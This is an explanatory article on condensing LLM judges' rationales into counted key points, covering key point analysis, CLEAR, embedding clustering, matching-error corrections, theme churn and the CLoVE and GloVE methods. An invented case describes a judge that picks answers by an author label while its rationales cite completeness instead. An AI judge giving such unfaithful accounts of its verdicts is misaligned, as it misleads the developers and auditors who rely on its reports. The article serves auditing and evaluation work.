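# Summarising the free-text rationales of language models and LLM judges

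## Judges, rationales and key points

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that scores, labels or ranks texts, usually ones written by other models. Developers use judges because paying people to grade thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A judge can also write a short explanation of each verdict, called a rationale. A large evaluation can produce tens of thousands of rationales, far more than anyone will read, so developers have begun to use software that condenses them into a rationale summary, a short list of recurring points with a count for each. Developers mostly want these summaries for finding faults in the model they are building. An auditor may want assurance that the judge applied its grading criteria correctly, which is harder to get from a summary.

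### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes judging as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, where one exists, a reference answer. The function can return a result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the text. Only the result and the explanation matter for a rationale summary.

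In practice the function is a prompt. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) casts the model as an expert evaluator, supplies a question and a response, and requires a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning written before the score. An early and much-cited set of judge prompts, published in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), uses the same order. This order suggests that the score follows from the reasoning, but it cannot establish that. Some judges write no rationale to summarise. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a template that includes the instruction that the model need not explain its choice.

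A criterion is one stated standard for a verdict, such as "the answer contains every step the user needs". A rubric is the full set of criteria, with the score levels and any rule for combining them. Some rubrics spell out much more than others. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three to grade the completeness of medical answers: a three-point scale for how serious the missing content is, a five-point scale based on potential harm to the patient, and a checklist specific to each question. The judge marks each checklist entry as met or not met, and the score is the fraction met.

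Judges also differ in what they compare. A pointwise judge grades one text by itself. A pairwise judge sees two texts and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates the pairwise form with collecting preferences and the pointwise form with work that needs an absolute grade, such as marking a student's solution against a rubric. One pairwise prompt, in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), shows the judge two summaries of the same document and asks for a verdict plus an explanation of two to four sentences. (Those document summaries are the texts under judgement, and have nothing to do with a summary of the judge's rationales.)

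Whether a judge compares two answers (pairwise) or scores one at a time (pointwise) affects what its rationale can mean. A pairwise judge may call one answer "more complete than the other" when both are bad. Pointwise scores also don't reliably predict pairwise preferences. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then fail to prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Counts of complaints from the two kinds of judging are therefore hard to compare.

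### From many rationales to one key point

Suppose a maker of washing machines tests two chatbots that answer customers' questions from the manual. A judge scores every answer from 1 to 5, and both chatbots average 3.5. One tends to leave out steps, while the other gives every step but invents part numbers. These faults need different repairs, but a developer can't tell from the average which repair to make. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *CLEAR*, which presents a tool for summarising judges' critiques. They write that scores alone give developers little insight into a model's behaviour, so developers fall back on tedious manual error analysis.

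The rationales contain the missing detail, but there are too many to read. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians, has 5,000 conversations and about 43,000 criteria, and the judge gives a separate pass or fail on each criterion (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*). If every verdict came with a rationale and a reader spent 20 seconds on each, one model's results would take almost 240 hours, or six working weeks. Reading a random sample works for common faults, but a fault that occurs in one answer out of 500 would be missing from about two-thirds of random samples of 200.

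Here are four invented rationales for the washing-machine chatbot, with the judge's scores:

- "Explains how to clean the filter but never mentions switching off the power." (3)
- "The part number is right, though the step of draining leftover water is missing." (4)
- "Ends before the customer learns how to put the filter back." (3)
- "Recommends a descaling product that the manual does not list." (2)

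Three of the four rationales make the same complaint in different words. A summary would replace them with one key point, "Leaves out a necessary step". A key point is a short statement that stands for many rationales making the same point. Matching means deciding which rationales express which key point. A key point's prevalence is the share of items whose rationales match it, here three out of four, or 75%. For a run of 2,000 answers, the developer might see a line such as "Leaves out a necessary step: 620 answers (31%)". One rationale can match several key points, so the percentages in a summary may add up to more than 100.

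The line is short, and therefore useful, because it leaves out most of the detail, including the scores and the praise for the correct part number. The count treats all omissions equally, although forgetting to mention the power could injure somebody and forgetting how the filter goes back in is a nuisance. The count also depends on how the key point is worded, since "Omits a safety warning" would have matched one rationale and "Incomplete or inaccurate" would have matched all four.

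### Three questions about the same list

Li and colleagues say that a judge's explanation lets users understand how the judge decides and shows them the strengths and weaknesses of the text under evaluation. These are separate questions that are easy to confuse, and an auditor has a third.

The developer wants to know what is wrong with the graded outputs, and can learn this from the line about 620 answers only if the critiques are also true. A judge without access to the manual may complain about a missing step that this particular machine does not require, or may fail to mention a real omission. The count of 620 would include the false complaints and exclude the omissions the judge missed, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

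*What reasons does the judge give?* The critiques don't have to be true to answer this question, because a false complaint is still a reason the judge gave. The answer does assume that the summary represents the rationales: the matches are right, every frequent complaint has a key point, and no key point goes beyond the rationales matched to it. Someone can check all this without opening the manual, by rereading a sample of rationales against the key points the software matched them to.

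A list of key points does not show whether the judge applied its criteria correctly. Suppose the rubric allows at most 2 for any answer that omits a needed safety step, but the judge gave a 3 to the answer that never mentions switching off the power. The fault in the rationale is real, the match to "Leaves out a necessary step" is right, and the count is right, yet the score breaks the rubric. Finding such errors requires an independent check against reference labels, which are verdicts the checker treats as correct. An expert can supply them by grading a sample without seeing the judge's scores. A tester can also create them, for instance by deleting the power warning from a good answer, which the judge should then score 2 or below.

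An LLM judge can reach the same verdict as an expert for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues give the example of a medical answer that a clinician and an LLM judge both called incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning against using weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen. The judge wanted advice on when to seek help and a mention of conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A key point like "Omits safety information" would cover both complaints, so an auditor who saw only the verdict and the key point would miss the difference.

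Independent checking also requires people to agree on what the criterion means. If a customer asks only how to clean the filter, for example, people may disagree about whether putting it back is a necessary step. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying such criteria must settle on one interpretation. If an expert settles on another, their disagreement is at least partly due to a defect in the rubric. Validation on one task also doesn't automatically carry over to another. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for documenting LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) draw on measurement theory, which ties validity to the interpretation of scores in a specific context. They object to treating a judge as validated for new tasks because it did well on old ones. On that view, grading washing-machine answers properly does not validate a judge for grading medical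 ones.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

According to Bagaria and colleagues, rubric-based judging assumes that verdicts arise from reasoning over the response with respect to the rubric. If that is true and the rationale records the reasoning, readers can use the rationale to see how the judge applied the criteria. Either condition can fail, and researchers use three terms to describe how an explanation can be good or bad.

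Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. A judge's rationale is faithful to the degree that it states the factors that produced the verdict. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful.

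Fidelity concerns rules about the judge's behaviour as a whole. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, distinguish local explanations, which cover a single decision, from global ones, which cover the policy behind all of them. A rationale is local. Rules that somebody draws from a rationale summary are global, and one can run them on the same items as the judge and count the matches. With J(x) for the judge's verdict on item x, R(x) for the verdict that the rules give, and N for the number of items:

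fidelity = (number of items where R(x) = J(x)) / N

An invented case shows how the three differ. A pairwise judge compares 100 pairs of washing-machine answers under a rubric with one criterion, completeness. In each pair, one answer is labelled "written by a technician" and the other "written by a chatbot". The label is a cue, meaning something shown to the judge that is not evidence of quality. The judge always picks the answer with the technician label. In its rationales, it never mentions the label and always praises the chosen answer for covering the necessary steps. The technician's answer is in fact more complete in 90 of the 100 pairs.

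In those 90 pairs the rationales are plausible, because a reader who compares the two answers will find the praise accurate and the choice sensible. None of them is faithful, since the label alone determined every verdict. The rule anyone would draw from a summary of the rationales, "prefer the more complete answer", matches the judge's verdict in 90 of 100 pairs, a fidelity of 0.90. If the labels are swapped and the answers stay the same, the judge chooses the less complete answer in 90 pairs, and the rule's fidelity falls to 0.10.

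So rules can have high fidelity on one set of items even if the rationales leave out the real cause of every verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating fidelity as a measure of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The judge and the completeness rule violate this assumption in 90 pairs. Low fidelity is more informative, because rules that often give different verdicts from the judge cannot adequately explain how it decides. Researchers do not always distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Gajcin and colleagues, for example, label their agreement measure "Fidelity (Faithfulness)", so a reader who sees rules described as "faithful" should check which of the two was measured.

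Asking people to rate the rationales would not have exposed the judge either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Wang (2026) gives a related warning about models that give accounts of human choices in the position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*. Wang argues that claims to predict a choice, to give a plausible reason for it and to explain it need separate evidence, because a model could predict choices accurately and write persuasive reasons for them without explaining them.

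A faithful rationale does not make a verdict right. If the judge had written "Answer 1 is better because a technician wrote it", the rationale would have been faithful, and it would have shown that the judge was ignoring the rubric. Nor do correct verdicts show that a rationale is faithful, since an expert applying the completeness criterion would have agreed with the judge on 90 of the original 100 pairs, although the judge never applied that criterion. To detect this, a tester needs pairs in which the worse answer is labelled as the technician's.

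## How rationales are reduced to key points

To produce a summary line such as "Leaves out a necessary step: 620 answers (31%)", software has to come up with the key point and then count the rationales that match it. Readers can't detect an error in either operation from the line alone. CLEAR, the IBM tool for summarising judges' critiques, takes both operations from key point analysis, which IBM researchers developed in 2020 for arguments in public debates.

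### Key point analysis

A survey about a controversial proposal can collect thousands of arguments, too many for a decision-maker to read. *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) proposed matching each argument to a short list of key points and reporting how many arguments match each one. In the paper's summary of arguments about banning homeschooling, for instance, 61 arguments match the key point "Mainstream schools are essential to develop social skills".

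In this first version, a professional debater wrote the list of key points without seeing any of the arguments. The debater spent ten minutes per side of each topic noting possible points, then merged related ones and kept at most seven. The team gave 7,000 arguments on 28 topics to annotators, who marked every key point that an argument matched, and kept the 6,568 arguments that had at least seven valid judgements. A match counted if at least 60% of an argument's annotators chose it. The debater's key points covered 72.5% of the arguments, and 4.7% clearly matched nothing. Annotators were too divided on the other 22.8% to settle on any answer. If people disagree this much about whether a rationale expresses a key point, there is no single correct count of the rationales that express it.

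Later that year Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, replaced the debater with software. Their method assumes that somebody in the collection has already worded each key point well. It works as follows:

1. Select candidates. The program keeps short single sentences that a separate model rates as good arguments. It drops sentences that open with a pronoun, since "It costs too much" makes no sense alone.
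2. Match. A language model trained on human-labelled pairs gives each comment a match score with every candidate. The comment goes to its best-scoring candidate, provided the score exceeds a threshold.
3. Remove duplicates. The program ranks candidates by their number of comments and works down the list. If a candidate matches a higher-ranked one too closely, the program deletes it and reassigns its comments.
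4. Count. The program ranks the remaining candidates again by their number of comments, and these are the key points.

Because the method can only pick existing sentences as key points, a key point may contain details that most of the comments matched to it lack. In a survey of residents of Austin, Texas, the top key point was "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion", which was matched to 9% of the comments. The best-matching comments complained about traffic and did not mention a monorail. Someone who read only the summary might conclude that 9% of residents wanted a monorail.

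The threshold also affects how many comments are counted under each key point. A value of 0.856 worked for debate arguments, but on product reviews it put about 90% of the comments on most topics under a single key point. The researchers raised it to 0.999 by hand after looking at the results, so the prevalence of a key point depends partly on human judgement.

Precision is the share of the program's matches that are right, and recall is the share of true matches that it finds. On debate arguments, the matcher that Bar-Haim and colleagues used had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.71. On the Austin survey, precision fell to 0.51 when the program had to match every comment to one of 20 key points, but rose to 0.76 when it could leave the weakest 40% of comments unmatched.

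Even the figures for debate arguments may overstate how well the matcher works, because the test data left out hard cases. The dataset excluded pairs on which the annotators were divided, and it dropped 135 of the debater's 378 key points because each had fewer than three matching arguments. Judges' rationales will contain plenty of unclear matches and rare points. They also mix praise with blame ("The part number is right, though the step of draining leftover water is missing"), which could cause matching errors. In the product reviews, the most common error was matching a comment to a key point that expressed the opposite opinion.

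*Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes later versions that group similar arguments first, then either have a model write a key point for each group or pick the group's most representative argument. Which approach gives better lists is hard to measure. *Enhancing Argument Summarization* (Khosravani, Huang and Trabelsi, 2024) found that ROUGE scores, a standard measure based on word overlap, did not separate good key points from poor ones.

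### How CLEAR works

Unlike key point analysis, CLEAR also produces the texts to be summarised. A judge reads each question and the model's answer, then writes a critique and gives a score, where 1 is full marks. The judge doesn't need a reference answer, although a developer can supply one.

The next step, discovery, produces the list of key points. Yehudai and colleagues use only critiques with a score below 1 for this step, partly to save computation and partly because they are looking for faults. They offer two ways to derive key points from the critiques.

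The classical way uses key point analysis, the 2020 method. An LLM first rewrites each critique in short sentences, because the older software works best on those. IBM's commercial version of the method then groups the sentences and selects the key points.

The other method uses an LLM for every step. The model first shortens each critique in a separate call. It then identifies recurring issues in batches of shortened critiques and merges duplicates into a final list of 3 to 15 key points. Finally, it matches each critique to the list, again with one call per critique. N critiques therefore need about 2N calls, plus a handful to build the list. The method runs only on low-scoring items, so a test of 2,000 answers in which 800 fall short of full marks needs roughly 1,600 calls.

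The two methods produce noticeably different key points. On one model's answers to school maths problems, the classical method produced "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect" and matched it to 11.2% of the answers. It's unlikely that so many answers went wrong at exactly step 7, so the key point probably stood for calculation errors in general. The LLM-based method wrote "Mathematical errors in calculations, including rounding and final steps", which is easier to use. But the model composed that sentence, so someone has to check that the critiques support all of it. Yehudai and colleagues compared the methods by reading their key points, which doesn't show which method matches critiques more accurately.

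The LLM-based method can miss uncommon complaints because it writes the list from at most 150 shortened critiques, however many there are. If a complaint occurs in 1% of the low-scoring critiques and the 150 are a random sample, it will be absent from 22% of such samples and occur at most once in 56%, too rarely to look like a recurring issue. Matching covers more critiques than discovery does, but it can only count complaints that are on the list.

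CLEAR has three modes, which differ in how much the user specifies in advance:

- In general mode the judge gets an all-purpose evaluation prompt, and all the key points come from its critiques.
- In task-specific mode the user gives the judge a list of issues to look for, and discovery can still add others.
- In static mode the user's list is the judge's only set of criteria. There is no discovery, and the program just matches critiques to the list.

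In static mode, an auditor could enter the rubric's criteria and get one count for each. A serious drawback is that a list of only those criteria has no line for a reason outside the rubric, such as "a technician wrote it".

The mode also changes what the judge writes, because the user's list goes into its prompt. For the same model and technical-support questions, the judge found no issue in 51.9% of answers in general mode, but only 18.5% in task-specific mode. Someone auditing an existing judge should therefore keep its prompt unchanged and summarise the rationales it has already written. CLEAR allows this because its last step can run on judgements made elsewhere.

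### Errors the judge passed with full marks

If key points are discovered only from low-scoring answers, the summary leaves out errors that the judge missed. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 washing-machine answers fail to mention switching off the power. The judge lowers the scores of 120 for this omission but gives the other 80 full marks. Even with perfect matching, the summary will report the omission in 6% of the answers when the true figure is 10%. If the judge fails to recognise that the power should be off and passes all 200, the summary will have no key point about it. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that errors the judge fails to identify compromise the final list.

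The summary makes overly harsh judges easier to catch than overly lenient ones. A harsh judge fills the list with complaints, and a developer can see that they are unfounded by opening a few examples. A lenient judge produces a short list with low counts, which is also what a developer would expect from a good chatbot.

The filter also discards some evidence that the judge did write down. For example, a rationale that reads "Never mentions the power, but otherwise excellent" might come with full marks. An auditor would want to see this, since it suggests that the judge noticed a fault but failed to apply the rubric. Running discovery on every rationale would include such cases, but it would require more calls and produce more praise to sort through.

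A summary of the judge's rationales leaves out errors that the judge never noticed, because no rationale mentions them. To find those errors, someone has to grade a random sample of the answers that got full marks. If an expert checks 150 and finds no errors, the error rate among all the full-mark answers is probably below 2% (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). A second LLM judge is cheaper, but it can miss the same errors as the first.

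### Clustering the rationales instead

A developer can also group rationales without asking an LLM about each one. The usual way is to turn each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then group similar embeddings.

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,976 explanations from 22 language models, which had filled in 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian and then explained their answers. The models were explaining questionnaire answers rather than judges' verdicts, but the grouping task is the same. The researchers removed stock phrases, computed embeddings of the explanations, and grouped them with UMAP and HDBSCAN. An expert with a background in psychology then interpreted the seven resulting clusters.

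UMAP makes the embeddings easier to cluster. An embedding can have more than a thousand dimensions, and in such a space most texts are about equally far apart, so crowded regions are hard to find. UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. It then places all the texts in a space with far fewer dimensions and repeatedly pulls linked texts together and pushes unlinked ones apart. Close neighbours mostly stay close, but distances between separate groups are less reliable, and the layout can change from run to run because the procedure is partly random.

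HDBSCAN then looks for crowded regions. It first measures how far each text is from its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 30 in this study. This is the text's core distance, which is small in a crowd and large for an isolated text. The algorithm then redefines the distance between any two texts a and b as

distance(a, b) = max(core distance of a, core distance of b, ordinary distance between a and b)

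so that isolated texts end up far from everything. Now imagine linking all texts that are closer together than some cutoff, and gradually lowering the cutoff. Links break, and big groups fall apart into smaller ones. HDBSCAN treats a break as a split into two clusters only if both parts reach a minimum size. Otherwise the smaller part drops out and the larger part carries on as the same cluster. In the end the algorithm keeps the clusters that hold together over a wide range of cutoffs, and labels the texts outside them as noise.

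Fedorinina and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 150, which is 7.6% of their texts. A reason that occurs in 100 explanations, or 5%, therefore cannot have its own cluster, however distinctive it is. HDBSCAN either labels those explanations as noise or puts them in a larger cluster about something else. A reason peculiar to a single model cannot have its own cluster either, because each model answered the 11 questionnaires at most nine times and so contributed at most 99 explanations.

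The researchers wanted large, conservative clusters, which is reasonable for finding common tendencies. They report that the texts within each cluster are very similar, but not how many explanations ended up as noise, so the share of explanations that the seven clusters describe is unknown. A developer looking for rare faults would need a much lower minimum cluster size. With a minimum of 20 instead of 150, a reason in 1% of the texts could form a cluster, but common reasons would be more likely to split into several clusters.

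The study also shows that key points can come from the prompt. Its prompt included an instruction to explain how the models model subjective states, and one cluster's characteristic phrase is "modeling subjective states". The prompt also included a question about which limitations of a language model had affected the answers, and another cluster is about having no personal experience. A judge's rationales could easily repeat the rubric in the same way. If the rubric lists completeness as a criterion, many rationales will mention it, so a high count for that key point is weak evidence that completeness decided the verdicts.

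HDBSCAN also puts each text in at most one cluster, even though a rationale may contain several complaints. Splitting rationales into single complaints beforehand would help. *In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026), a study of how 1,004 Americans describe their race, gender and sexual orientation, avoids the problem by using a sparse autoencoder. This small neural network re-expresses each embedding as a combination of a few features from a fixed set. An LLM reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and names the theme they share. It then checks every text for every theme, so one text can have several. Researchers still have to choose the number of features. In this study, 32 features produced little repetition, while 64 revealed some new patterns but also many duplicates.

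### What matching errors do to the counts

Even with a good list, matching errors can make the counts badly wrong, especially for rare key points. Let p be the true prevalence of a key point and r the matcher's recall. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of rationales *without* the key point that the program matches to it anyway. The observed prevalence q is then

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

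Take an illustrative matcher with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and a run of 20,000 rationales.

| True prevalence | Correct matches | False matches | Observed prevalence | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 | 990 | 5.8% | 15% |
| 10% | 1,700 | 900 | 13% | 65% |
| 30% | 5,100 | 700 | 29% | 88% |

A key point with a true prevalence of 10% appears in the summary at 13%, an error most developers could accept. One with a true prevalence of 1% appears at 5.8%, and about six out of seven of its matches are false. The first key point is ten times as common as the second, but the summary makes it look only about twice as common. The prevalence of very common key points is slightly underestimated, because the program misses more true matches than it adds false ones.

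These error rates are not unusually bad. The precision and recall that Bar-Haim and colleagues report for debate arguments imply a false-positive rate of about 3%, so a true prevalence of 1% would appear as roughly 4% with their matcher. They argue that imperfect precision is tolerable because if 10% of comments match a key point and half of those matches are wrong, the point still applies to 5% of the comments and deserves attention. The argument is reasonable for common points but weaker for a key point that appears at 5.8% when its true share is 1%, and it doesn't account for comments that the matcher missed.

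If r and f are known, the true prevalence follows from rearranging the formula:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

This gives (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.10 for the first case and (0.058 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.01 for the second. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction works only if r is larger than f. If q is smaller than f, the result is negative, a sign that at least one of the estimates is off.

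To estimate r and f, somebody has to label rationales by hand without seeing the program's matches. The sample must include rationales that the program did not match, because the matched ones alone are enough to estimate precision but not recall. The error rates will differ between key points, since "Incomplete or inaccurate" is easier to match by mistake than "Omits a safety warning". Annotators should therefore check each rationale for every key point.

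Suppose they label 500 random rationales and 50 of them express the key point. The corrected prevalence is then 10%, give or take 2.6 percentage points (a 95% margin). Oddly, this is no better than ignoring the software and dividing 50 by 500, which has the same margin. The labels do more good if the developer works out the error rate separately for matched and unmatched rationales:

p = (share matched × share of matches that are right) + (share unmatched × share of unmatched rationales that are misses)

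With the same 500 labels, this cuts the margin to about 1.8 points. The correction with r and f is more useful when the developer wants to apply the same matcher and key points to later runs without labelling again. The correction assumes the error rates stay the same, which may not be true if a new chatbot fails in new ways.

A random sample of 500 rationales is nearly useless for rare key points. At a true prevalence of 1%, it contains about five examples, and the corrected estimate is 1% plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 11,000 hand-labelled rationales that lack the key point, because the estimate depends so heavily on the false-positive rate f. Reading all 1,160 matches is much quicker, taking about six and a half hours at 20 seconds each. This would confirm 170 of them and establish a prevalence of at least 0.85%, but it would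 not find the 30 missed cases among the 18,840 unmatched rationales.

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, but people also disagree about matches. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. When Bar-Haim and colleagues had two panels of seven people label the same 300 pairs, the kappa between the panels' majority votes was 0.63. On a similar task, LLMs seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Wang and colleagues compared LLM and human labels for 24 themes, on 100 responses each, and found a median kappa of 0.65. The tasks differ, so the two figures may be close by coincidence.

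### Missing, duplicated and unstable key points

Correcting the counts does not help if the list of key points is poor. *Position* (2025), a paper on finding themes in clinical transcripts, proposes comparing an LLM's list of themes with one written by people. Coverage is the share of human themes that have a sufficiently similar LLM theme. Redundancy is the average similarity among the LLM's own themes, and novelty is the share of LLM themes with no human counterpart. The paper warns that the two lists rarely match one to one, since a single LLM theme may correspond to several human ones.

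Merging rationales into broad key points can hide a rare reason. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), an LLM produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did. Applied to rationales, the same tendency would fold "Omits a safety warning" into "Incomplete instructions". The count would still include the rationales about safety, but readers of the list couldn't tell that any rationale had mentioned it.

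LLMs can also make the opposite mistake and split one theme into several. Experts who reviewed LLM-generated themes for *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) rated them as strong overall but sometimes fragmented, and suggested merging overlapping ones. Splitting a theme also splits its count. CLEAR has a step for merging duplicates, yet one of its lists contains both "Omission of necessary details or steps" (36.3% of answers) and "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses" (31.2%). One critique can match both, so readers cannot tell from these figures how many answers were incomplete.

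The list can also change when nothing else does. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked eight frontier models the same questions about the same customer feedback up to ten times each, for example what the top three pain points were. They then compared every pair of runs. Two themes counted as the same if the embeddings of their names were similar enough. With K₁ and K₂ for the number of themes in the two runs, and M for the number they share, the measure is

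theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

If two lists of five themes share two, their churn is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. On 100 records, the most stable of the models that reliably produced valid output had an average churn of 0.616, so on average more than half of the themes in one run had no counterpart in the next.

Part of this churn may come from the questions, because when the third and fourth most common complaints are nearly tied, the top three will sometimes include one and sometimes the other. Measured churn also depends on how similar two names must be to count as the same theme. For that model on 1,000 records, it was 0.44 with a lenient threshold, 0.62 with the researchers' chosen one, and 0.81 with a strict one. Even 0.44 is high for a list meant to guide repairs.

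Splitting the records into batches did not reduce churn. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn was 0.765 when the model read everything at once and 0.841 when it analysed ten batches separately and then combined the results. CLEAR's LLM-based discovery also merges results from batches, but it differs in other ways, such as counting matches in a separate step, so 0.841 is not an estimate of CLEAR's churn. Yehudai and colleagues do not report how much CLEAR's key points change between runs.

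*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) reports much better stability, with kappas above 0.80 for all three models tested over six runs each. But the models read a single interview transcript, not hundreds of short texts. Even on that transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro's consensus themes appeared in only 50% to 83% of its runs.

Fixing the list of themes in advance did help. When Bagal and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 access to a stored set of themes, with every record already assigned to them, churn on the 1,000 records fell to 0.104. Whenever a theme appeared in two runs, its count was identical. This stability is partly built in, because the assignments were made once and reused, and the researchers note that rebuilding the set could bring the instability back. They also measured only stability, so their results don't rule out a fixed list repeating the same mistake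 every time.

A fixed list is still better for comparing two chatbots, or the same chatbot before and after a repair, because otherwise a change in the counts may just reflect a change in the key points. The developer could run discovery several times, keep the key points that recur, and have a person merge duplicates before fixing the list. The list won't include new kinds of fault, but the developer can look for them among the rationales that match no key point. Bar-Haim and colleagues suggested using unmatched arguments this way in their first paper, where they were the ones the debater had not expected.

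## Summaries checked against the judge's decisions

CLEAR does not test whether the key points in its summaries predict the judge's scores. In October 2025, Gajcin and colleagues proposed a method that collects reasons for individual verdicts, condenses them into rules, and tests how closely the rules match the judge's decisions on a set of prompts.

The researchers tried the method on harm detection, where a judge labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. The judges were Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models built for this task. A separate LLM, rather than the judges, wrote the reasons, so the rules condense one model's guesses about why another model reached its verdicts. High fidelity would show that these guesses are useful for predicting the verdicts, but not whether a judge's own rationales are. An auditor could test that by feeding the judge's rationales into the later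 steps.

### CLoVE explains one verdict

The first half of the method, CLoVE (Contrastive Local Verifiable Explanations), handles one prompt at a time:

1. An LLM called the generator proposes concepts that support the judge's verdict and concepts that count against it.
2. A program called LIME estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the verdict.
3. A verifier checks the proposed concepts against the important words.
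4. The surviving concepts form an explanation: this verdict, BECAUSE of one concept, DESPITE another.

In an invented example, someone asks, "What's the quickest way to kill a carp before I cook it?", and the judge labels this harmless. The generator might propose "food preparation" in favour of the verdict and "killing an animal" against it. If LIME scores both "cook" and "kill" as important, the verifier can tie each concept to a word, and the explanation reads "harmless BECAUSE food preparation DESPITE killing an animal". If the generator had also proposed "educational purpose", the verifier should reject it, because no important word relates to education. The DESPITE part shows what the supporting concept had to outweigh, and distinguishes this explanation from one for a soup recipe request.

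LIME needs only the judge's inputs and outputs. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) describes the procedure: LIME samples variants around one input, records the classifier's decision on each, and fits a linear model to the results. For text, the variants are usually copies with some words deleted. Let x be the original prompt, x′ a variant, f(x′) the judge's output for it, and π(x, x′) a weight that is larger for variants closer to the original. LIME then looks for the linear model g that minimises

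sum over all variants of π(x, x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))²

Each word has one coefficient in g. If f is the judge's probability of "harmful", a coefficient of −0.45 for "cook" means that keeping the word lowers the probability by about 0.45, while +0.30 for "kill" means that keeping that word raises it by 0.30. With 500 variants per prompt, explaining 1,000 verdicts would take half a million calls to the judge, which is feasible with a small guard model but expensive with a large one.

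The verifier's check is limited because the word "kill" would support "killing an animal", "violence" and "animal cruelty" equally well, and LIME cannot show which of the three affected the verdict, if any did. A direct test would change one concept and leave the rest of the prompt alone. For example, replacing the carp with a neighbour changes the victim but keeps the word "kill". If the verdict flips, it depends on the victim and not only on that word.

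Another limitation is that the verifier can reject concepts but cannot propose them. For the earlier judge that always prefers the answer labelled "written by a technician", LIME would probably give "technician" a large coefficient, but the explanation will leave out the author's job if the generator never proposes it as a concept. An auditor could use the same data to list the important words that no concept accounts for.

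Which words count as important also depends on the scoring method. Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, compared seven methods of scoring words on nine text datasets. The methods disagreed strongly, even after the researchers combined the scores over many texts. The researchers had expected rough agreement because every method was explaining the same model. They argue that when two methods conflict like this, at least one is unreliable, and possibly both. A verifier built on a different word-scoring method might therefore accept different concepts.

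Other researchers look for concepts by comparing the texts that judges prefer and reject. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, have an LLM identify concepts that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, then fit a regression that relates the concepts to the preferences. Their method also produces global explanations and covers LLM judges, which challenges GloVE's claim to be the first of its kind. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* extracts concepts from embeddings to find influences that nobody has thought to look for. In its comparison, sparse autoencoders gave much more interpretable features than the alternatives. This approach is more likely to find the technician label, although a feature that predicts a verdict may not have caused it.

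### GloVE turns explanations into rules

GloVE (Global Verifiable Explanations) combines the explanations of many verdicts into a graph in which every concept is a node. The nodes are grouped by verdict, and a link joins two concepts that appear in the same explanation, such as "food preparation" (for harmless) and "killing an animal" (for harmful).

With thousands of prompts, this graph is too large to read, so the program shrinks it by clustering similar concepts. An LLM called the labeler then writes a label for each cluster. "Killing a carp", "boiling a live lobster" and "wringing a chicken's neck" might be labelled "killing an animal for food". The program then checks that the concepts in the cluster entail the label, meaning the label must apply whenever they do. "Animal cruelty" should fail this check. GloVE repeats the clustering, labelling and checking to condense the graph further.

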